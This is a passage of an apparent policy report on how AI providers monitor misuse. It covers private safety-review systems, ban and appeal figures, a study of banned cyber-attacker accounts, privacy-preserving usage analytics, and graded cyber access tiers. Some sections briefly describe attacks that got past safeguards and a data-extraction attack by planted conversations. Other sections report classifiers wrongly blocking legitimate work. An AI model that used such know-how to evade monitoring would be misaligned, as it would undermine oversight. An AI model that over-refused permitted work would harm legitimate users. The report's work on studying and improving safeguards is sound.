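5. The customer investigates in its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain what it was doing, it can choose to share the relevant text.

In a second version, which OpenAI calls Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted content on its own infrastructure and the customer controls the keys. This suits customers that don't want to run their own storage and accept OpenAI holding the encrypted records.

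Both versions make an exception for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images for its staff to review because US law requires it to report such material. Neither version covers consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness on one of those plans gets weaker protection than a hospital that sends patients' records through the API.

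iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI began introducing the system in September. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the customer-storage version as an option for approved customers. OpenAI was also testing a companion product, Private Inference, with a small group of companies. Private Safety Processing controls who can read the records of an exchange, while Private Inference is meant to keep the text isolated from OpenAI even while the model processes it. Private Inference uses confidential computing, which processes the text inside a sealed part of the hardware.

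### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also leaves the records with the customer, but it gives the customer a larger part in deciding what to do about a flag:

1. Prompts and answers go to the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer encrypts them with its own keys. According to Anthropic, neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
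2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, makes what the company's Jon Turow described to Metz as occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data.
3. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer can collect it from storage or feed it into the tools that its security team already uses.
4. Anthropic receives an alert too, but cannot open the related data.
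5. The customer's own staff read the underlying conversations and decide how to respond.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though customers pay their cloud company for storing and moving the data. Customers can choose any combination of their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic says none of these options changes how the model behaves, what the API costs or how many requests a customer can make.

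Anthropic opened a public beta in late November 2026 for eligible organisations. Support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come.

The table compares the two systems with the original June rule, using the customer-storage version of OpenAI's system.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google for customers of their clouds | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
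| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, with customer keys as an option for some | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through a logged process | Category and severity of the risk | An alert without the conversation |
| Who reviews a flag | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, while OpenAI decides on restrictions | The customer |
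| Stage in late November 2026 | Still the default for the listed models | Gradual introduction since September | Public beta |

The new systems shift much of the review work to the customer. At the invented 1% false-positive rate from the earlier base-rate example, they would flag about 500 innocent people at a bank with 50,000 employees using Claude. Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take about 83 hours. The real number should be much lower, because Anthropic says it looks for signs of serious misuse, but somebody at the bank still has to review the alerts.

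A large bank already employs people who can investigate a Safety Case. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security calls these customers a self-selected group of large buyers. A small medical practice may have equally sensitive records but nobody to investigate a Safety Case.

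The same scans also help customers by revealing when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. A company would want to know about this even if Anthropic didn't require monitoring, which makes the review time easier to justify.

### What the provider loses when it cannot read flagged text

Anthropic accepts that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under the new systems, the reviewer works for the customer, which is often an improvement. If a bank's employee asks for help breaking into a payment system, the bank can find out in minutes whether the employee had permission to test it, while a reviewer at Anthropic would see only the conversation.

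The arrangement works badly when the customer is the attacker, because the provider has only an alert to act on. A front company would also receive the alert, learn that the provider had noticed something, and have a strong incentive to dismiss the case.

Approving customers in advance reduces this risk. OpenAI offers zero data retention only to organisations it has approved, and Anthropic likewise limits its system to eligible ones. In effect, the provider asks for more verification from customers whose text it cannot read. But approval does little against an attacker who has stolen an approved customer's key. In that case, much depends on how quickly the customer's staff respond.

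In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. The replacement may be Private Retention or the stricter Safety Retention, which is for cases where OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag as a potential violation, and its staff can read it. The promise that nobody at OpenAI will read a customer's text is therefore conditional. The exception is sensible, though the notice gives a guilty customer time to leave before OpenAI can read anything.

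Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, sees the disagreement as one about evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says that Anthropic's original policy gave the provider enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI's system gives the provider an alert but leaves the case with the customer. He also observes that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. "Zero data retention" has thus come to mean that the provider retains nothing it can read. Someone still keeps records that an intruder or a court could try to obtain.

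Gogia thinks such systems are feasible and that the difficulty is verifying that they work as the provider describes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, is more enthusiastic and describes a shift from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems that make looking impossible. This requires a way for customers to check which software processes their data. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali points to remote attestation, which lets a machine prove to an outsider what code it is running. Tetali rejects the idea that safety and privacy must be traded against each other. Attestation could show whether the provider can read the text, but it would not help the provider judge an ambiguous alert.

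Another, less obvious drawback is that Anthropic does not use the data in its new system to train its classifiers. If a classifier keeps flagging a bank's authorised security tests, Anthropic will learn of the mistake only if the bank reports it.

Patterns that span several customers may also be harder to find. A scan of one company's storage can link accounts within that company. To link them with accounts at another company, the provider would have to compare alerts, billing details or network data, because it has no access to either company's conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on how much misuse its new system catches compared with ordinary retention.

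### Bans, appeals and reversals

Wrongful suspension is the most disruptive of the five obstructions, and Anthropic publishes some relevant figures. The series begins with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025, February edition) and continues with the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, August), the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026, January) and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, July). The last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

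| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals ÷ appeals | Reversals ÷ bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase alongside the figures. In February it blamed three Chinese developers for about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but that is only 0.2% of the bans in that half-year, so those accounts can't make up much of the rise.

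It is tempting to read the final column as an error rate and conclude that fewer than 4 bans in 1,000 were mistaken. But a reversal requires a wrongly banned user to appeal and then to win. Some people will open another account or move to a competitor instead, and some justified appeals will fail. How many mistakes lie behind the 42,000 reversals depends on how often each of these things happens. The following table tries three sets of invented assumptions, and supposes that every reversal corrected a real mistake:

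| Assumption about wrongly banned users | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| All of them appealed and won | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| Half appealed, and 80% of those won | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| One in ten appealed, and half of those won | 840,000 | 7.4% |

The share of appeals that succeed is no better as an error rate. Applying the 10.6% to all banned accounts would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans, but people who know they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal than people who run fraudulent accounts in bulk.

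Other features of the data make comparison difficult. An appeal decided in January may concern a ban from December. Reviewers can also mistakenly restore an attacker's account. In the first two periods, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban, while the later editions also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. A ban for using Claude from an unsupported country can be correct under those rules even if the user's requests were harmless.

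None of these percentages gives the chance that an innocent user will lose their account. That chance is the number of wrongful bans divided by the number of innocent users, and Anthropic publishes neither number.

The totals also combine very different losses. A reversal could restore a student's chatbot account or the account a company uses to run its product. Anthropic does not separate businesses from individuals or say how long appeals take. A company that gets its account back after three weeks may already have lost customers, but its case would appear in the table as a successful appeal.

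A provider could estimate its errors much more directly by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If it also published how long reversals took, business customers could judge the risk of depending on the service. Reviewing bans of customers under the new privacy systems would require their cooperation, because only they could show the reviewers what the account had been used for.

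## What the records show and how they refine the policy

By joining what it has verified about each account with the account's recorded history, a provider obtains five kinds of data that can inform the finer rules Irregular recommends adding later:

| Data | Where the provider finds it | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for what | Requests sorted by topic and by what the provider has verified | Which capabilities need a check, and how strict a check |
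| How often legitimate users are blocked | Reviewed samples of blocked requests, and complaints | Where to loosen a classifier or open a category |
| How behaviour develops before a ban | The dated flags of banned accounts | When to warn, restrict or ban |
| What appeals reveal | Reversed bans, sorted by the rule behind each ban | Which rule to rewrite first |
| Which accounts return | New accounts that match banned ones | Whether sign-up checks are too easy to pass again |

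If 95% of requests to analyse malware came from accounts with a verified employer in the security industry, the provider could limit the task to such accounts and inconvenience few people. The same rule would shut out most of the feature's users if most requests came from hobbyists who had confirmed only an email address.

A provider can sort users only by facts it has collected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, a reason missing from its first statement on the June export order.

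Block rates are harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct blocks and mistakes, so somebody has to read a sample to separate them. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its systems may also occasionally flag legitimate activity, including activity unrelated to cybersecurity.

Complaints show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how common they are. SC Media, summarising a report by The Register, describes more than 30 complaints in April 2026 from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that apparently harmless work had been flagged. Some users with an approved exemption for cybersecurity found that the exemption did not work when they used the API. The fault probably lies in how the verification record reaches the classifier, so loosening the classifier would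 not fix it.

The dates of flags help a provider set its thresholds. If half of banned attackers finish their harmful work within 30 requests of the first flag, a rule that takes effect only after 100 requests is too late to stop them. Appeals help the provider find bad rules. Anthropic publishes only the total number of reversals, but a provider can sort its own by cause. A rule that produces 5% of bans and 40% of reversals should be reviewed first.

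Records of banned users who return show how well verification works. If they come back within a day on a new phone number, the phone check is too easy to pass.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines how attackers behave before a ban. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and company investigators had found them. These are a subset of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about what each one had done.

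The researchers summarised each account's activity and extracted the attack methods from the summaries. They matched these to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as avoiding detection, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

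Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still scores well above zero. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

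Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of these 832 users (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also write that more attackers are using AI, but a selected subset of bans cannot establish that.

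The study's most useful result for policy concerns three traditional signs of a dangerous user, all of which turned out to be weak:

- Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation. AI can now carry out expert steps for people who could not do them alone.
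- The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.
- The choice of interface made no measurable difference. Users of the chatbot, the API and the programming tools had similar risk profiles, and 80% of all the accounts had misused Claude Code.

The Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. A rule that escalated accounts by the number of techniques would have treated them all alike.

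Activity inside a victim's network was a better sign of risk. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Theft of stored passwords and use of remote connections were also several times more common among the highest-risk accounts. Part of this relationship may come from the scoring, which gives such activities the most weight.

Anthropic expects even this sign to become less useful as more attackers use AI in the later stages of an attack. It considers scaffolding a more durable sign. Scaffolding is the code an attacker builds around a model so that the model can carry out one stage after another with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for that kind of orchestration, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

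Informed by the study, Anthropic is extending its classifiers to the techniques associated with high scores and now directs riskier dual-use work to its verification programme. Verification matters because all 832 accounts in the study were malicious. Without legitimate users for comparison, the results can be used to rank attackers but not to distinguish them from defenders such as hired penetration testers, who also move laterally.

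### Learning what legitimate users do

To learn what legitimate users do, a provider has to study ordinary conversations, most of which give nobody a reason to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's method of finding patterns in these conversations without showing them to staff:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
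2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster.
5. Another check removes clusters whose summaries still contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to something much narrower.

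In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, so 10 million would cost around $4,900 at the same rate.

Anthropic runs a different version for safety work. It leaves out the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. This version exposed a network of automated accounts that broke the rules by coordinating requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, although no single conversation broke them.

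Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning conversations were on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers had also missed harmful material, such as translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

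Clio's privacy protection depends on models following instructions, so it has no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic target chats. Anthropic considers planting conversations this way far too difficult on its real service, but the researchers disagree.

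Google's alternative is Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built on differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two collections of conversations that differ by one conversation, M is the analysis, and E is any set of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

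Urania meets the limit by adding random noise at each step that draws on more than one conversation. It computes noisy cluster centres and sizes, and skips small clusters. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania uses noisy counts to select which keywords to keep. The model that writes the summary receives only those keywords, so an attacker who plants instructions in a conversation cannot make it repeat somebody else's text.

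*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to analyze 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nobody looked at an individual prompt or image. The privacy limit for all the statistics together was an ε of at most 0.04, so adding or removing one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4% (e^0.04 ≈ 1.04), apart from the additive term δ.

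Because differential privacy hides the effect of any one conversation, it also hides a lone attacker. It therefore suits the study of common, legitimate use, but a provider needs traceable records to investigate abuse.

Existing private methods also tend to publish each attribute separately, according to *SHIP* (2026), which tests Urania alongside other methods with strict guarantees. A provider might then learn what share of requests concern exploits and what share come from verified users. To set a rule, it would need to know what share of exploit requests come from verified users.

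Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one resulting study, in which a Stanford laboratory found that people handed consequential work to Claude in more than half of the conversations. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. A provider that counts every wrongful block as a minor annoyance may therefore underestimate the harm.

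### One refinement cycle

In a hypothetical example, a provider allows 10 million requests a month and blocks another 200,000 as suspected cyber misuse. Reviewers judge a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests without seeing the classifier's reasons, and find 920 benign and 80 harmful.

With a sample of this size, the provider can be 95% confident that between 90% and 94% of all blocked requests are benign. That is about 184,000 wrongful blocks a month. These blocks regularly interrupt security workers, but they affect fewer than 2% of benign requests, so most users would never notice them.

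The reviewers then sort the benign requests by purpose. In 600 of the 920, people were testing their own code for weaknesses. Six of the 80 harmful requests looked the same, except that the code belonged to somebody else. If the provider opened this category to everyone, it would release about 120,000 benign requests a month and 1,200 harmful ones.

It opens the category to verified users only. Suppose that they send 70% of the benign requests and 20% of the harmful ones:

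| Requests per month to test code | Benign | Harmful | Benign requests per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to nobody | 0 | 0 | – |
| Open to verified users | 84,000 | 240 | 350 |
| Open to everyone | 120,000 | 1,200 | 100 |

Reviewers then read 1,000 of the newly allowed requests each month and expect to find about three harmful ones. The provider decides in advance to close the category and investigate if they find ten or more. If nothing had changed, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 months. Setting the rule beforehand helps because attackers may hear that claiming the code is their own now works, and staff will be reluctant to withdraw a popular feature.

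Reviewers also need to check what the classifier let through. They sample 3,000 of the 10 million allowed requests and find no misuse. This sounds reassuring, but it rules out less than it seems to. If p is the true share of harmful requests, the chance of finding none in the sample is

(1 − p)^3000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.001, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 harmful requests among the 10 million. If the reviewers recognise only half of the misuse they read, this upper limit doubles to 20,000.

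To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 requests without finding any misuse. At two minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours. Sampling where misuse is most likely takes less time. Suppose that 100,000 of the allowed requests concern exploits. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and find no misuse, the group probably contains at most about 100 harmful requests, but this doesn't show how many of the other 9.9 million are harmful.

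In the example, a sample of 1,000 is plenty to prove that a rule is too strict, but a sample of 3,000 cannot prove that the rules are strict enough. A provider that bases its policy on such data without allowing for this imbalance will tend to loosen the policy.

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in a similar way. It launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. By August, these changes had reduced biology interventions by about 85% in its tests, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

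In cybersecurity, Anthropic first became stricter after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic did not open vulnerability discovery to all users until September, with Fable 5.1, and it still sent penetration testing to weaker models.

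Commercial pressure, like the data, favored fewer interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement gives no rate. The public therefore knows how much less often the safeguards interrupt people, but not how much more misuse gets through.

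### Biases in the records and remedies for them

Records of misuse contain only detected misuse. If a classifier recognises clumsy attackers and misses careful ones, the provider's data will make attackers look clumsy. The basic remedy is to audit random samples of allowed requests and unflagged accounts. A provider can also hire testers to run simulated attacks from accounts unknown to its monitoring staff, and count how many attacks the staff catch.

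Comparing two detection methods gives another estimate of how many malicious accounts go undetected. Suppose one method finds 200 malicious accounts, another finds 150, and 60 appear on both lists. The second method caught 60 of the first method's 200, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all malicious accounts and found 150, there are 500 in total. The two lists together contain 290, so about 210 remain undetected. This works only if the methods are independent. Two classifiers that look for the same words will overlap heavily, and the estimated total will be too low.

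Offenders also adapt, and Anthropic expects them to adapt to the signs found in the study of 832 accounts. Providers can limit the damage by giving each rule a review date and retesting it against current attack methods. They can also share what they learn, since a banned user who moves to a competitor looks like a new customer there. Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry, and is drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

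Sharing names would be riskier than sharing methods. If providers exchanged lists of banned people, one company's mistake could block an innocent user from every major model.

A provider seldom observes real-world harm. It may know that a user wrote malware without knowing whether anyone ran it. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio covers only what happens within conversations, and the score in the 832-account study counts potential as well as observed impact. Organisations that investigate break-ins see the damage but often cannot tell whether AI contributed. Both would benefit from combining their records, and Anthropic has started to do this by contributing data to Verizon's annual report on data breaches. A provider could also contact the apparent victims in a sample of its cases to learn how often a high risk score corresponds to actual damage.

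The labels often come from the system under review. When Tamkin and colleagues looked for errors in Anthropic's classifiers, they treated Claude's ratings as the correct answer. If Claude and the classifiers make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

Claude can also exaggerate when it labels conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that legal guidance may appear in a cluster description as "uncredentialed legal advice." If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option. A stronger remedy is to have outside experts label a random sample without seeing Claude's labels, and to publish how often the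 two sets of labels agree.

Finally, providers choose what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when this would serve the public. A provider also has reasons to announce a fall in false positives and say little about false negatives. Providers could address this by committing in advance to publish a fixed set of figures on schedule, including the totals needed to calculate error rates, whether or not the results are flattering.

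Anthropic's 2026 pilot is an early example of outside review. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They could publish results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and material that might help people break its rules. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, including descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

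The arrangement still left Anthropic with considerable control. It chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and ran it on its own servers. The researchers never saw a conversation, so they could not check Claude's labels against the text. Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. The pilot also excluded business and API customers, so outsiders could not see the security work that companies do with Claude.

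## Graded access programmes built on the two measures

Graded access means giving users different capabilities or safeguards according to what the provider has verified about them. An applicant supplies evidence of legitimacy, such as an ID, a company registration or a record of published security research. The provider matches the safeguards to that evidence, for example by letting a security team analyse malware but still blocking requests to deploy ransomware. The provider keeps monitoring the account after approval and withdraws access if the account's behaviour or security no longer fits what it approved.

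A graded access programme depends on both baseline measures, because verification provides the evidence for deciding how much access each user gets, and monitoring provides most of the grounds for withdrawing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have built the most detailed examples in cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By May OpenAI offered three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for work such as authorised penetration testing. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised offensive work.

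The tiers loosen different safeguards. A cyber request can fail because a system outside the model blocks it, or because the model itself declines. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the outside blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusals in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. The company compared them on an internal set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits:

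| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here, which means the model would have refused nearly all of these requests even if nothing outside it had intervened. Most of the requests were the kind OpenAI reserves for Red, so the figures don't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work. They also measure how often a model responds, regardless of whether its answer works.

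Blue users have since fallen behind on newer models. OpenAI loosens the safeguards for them on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but keeps the standard ones on GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. It says it is working on extending Blue to Astra. Even Red users need a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which was released in November.

To apply for Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and a hardware security key, and pass an ID check. OpenAI does not accept a passkey (a cryptographic login credential) stored on a phone or in a password manager, because someone could copy or synchronise it to another device. The account must use a security mode that disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. These requirements make a verified account much harder to steal, but a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

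OpenAI announced that individuals would need hardware keys from 1 September 2026, and its help pages gave existing users until 1 October. Someone who turns off the security mode or removes their only qualifying key can lose access, and would then have to repeat the ID check and reapply.

Organisations follow a different route, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The identity firm Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible and suitable. For Red, the organisation must also make its staff log in through a single company-controlled system. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from an approved list of network addresses, so a stolen key would work only from those addresses.

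After OpenAI approves a customer, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular staff or API projects. People who log in to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through ChatGPT must also turn it on before making a request. This reduces the number of people and programs that can misuse the approval, deliberately or by accident. A company that runs a public chatbot, for instance, can leave Daybreak off for the chatbot's traffic. OpenAI requires this, because it forbids customers to pass Daybreak access on to outsiders.

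OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and applicants elsewhere cannot qualify however good their record.

OpenAI's verification process has failed at least once. The company found a technical fault in it and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised, called the fault its own error and asked the users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. In its notice, OpenAI did not describe the fault or say whether any unsuitable applicant had been approved.

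Removing the accounts was a reasonable precaution if OpenAI could no longer trust their verification, but honest users lost access because of the mistake. To regain it, they had to meet the requirements in force when they reapplied, which could be stricter than those they had first met. A security team that relies on such a programme therefore needs another tool ready in case it loses access during an attack.

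### Anthropic's two programmes become one

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, organisations that would use it to secure important software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Glasswing started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and added 150 in June. Anthropic said that a wider release needed safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and that it knew of no developer that had built them.

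A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into an expanded one under the same name. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models still have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work, although anyone can use them to review code or fix known flaws.

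The new programme has three tiers. This table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
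| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the security work | Also proof of a security programme or of professional standing | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that the Red Team tier blocks |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
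| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Anthropic asks for the most varied evidence at the Red Team tier. A company with its own team of authorised attackers must show that it runs a serious security programme. A current security certificate would be enough, as would a bug bounty scheme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The company must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of the team's skill.

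A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can submit a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document such as a client reference. These records are evidence of purpose as well as identity, because an attacker would have to build or steal a professional history in addition to a passport.

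These programmes still do not verify each job. Anthropic receives confirmation that the company authorises its tests, but does not ask the owner of each target system before the work begins. A dishonest employee at an approved company could attack a system they were not authorised to test.

Applicants must also attest to security controls. At the Defense tier these are multi-factor login and API keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the login method must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic's software can enforce some of these rules. It keeps a workspace inactive until its keys comply, but it has no comparable way to confirm that a background check was thorough.

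Everyone in the programme must accept data retention unless their organisation already has an exemption. Once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available to them, organisations can instead keep the records in their own cloud. Access through Amazon Bedrock is limited to exempt organisations for now, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flags that the programme requires by default. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier.

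Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that serves clients needs further approval for each service, and Anthropic currently accepts only arrangements in which clients cannot direct the model or see its raw output. This prevents a verified firm from reselling access with looser safeguards to unverified people.

### The test of Claude Opus 5.5

Before the expansion, Anthropic tested whether the safeguards differed between tiers as intended. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of 10 challenges under each setting, or 50 trials per setting:

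| Setting | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model succeeded in 34 of 50 cases (68%) under Red Team Access, and the 16 failures were due to lack of ability, since no safeguard intervened. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate with no safeguards at all, which serves as a proxy for Specialized Access. The Red Team safeguards therefore did not measurably reduce an authorised tester's success rate on these challenges.

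The test is good evidence that Anthropic can apply very different safeguards to the same model, because the difference between 0 and 34 completed operations is far too large to be chance. The exact rates are less certain. Even if the trials were independent, 50 successful blocks in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. Five attempts at the same challenge are probably not independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

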